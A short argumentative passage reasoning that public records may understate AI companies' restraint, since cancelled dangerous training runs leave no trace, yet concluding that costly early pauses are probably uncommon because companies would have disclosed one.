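Public records could make companies look less restrained than they are. A company that quietly cancels a dangerous training run leaves no public trace, and the warning that led to the decision might be too sensitive to publish. But companies have strong reasons to publicize their sacrifices, especially when they are asking governments to trust them. If costly early pauses were common, at least one leading company would probably have disclosed one by now.
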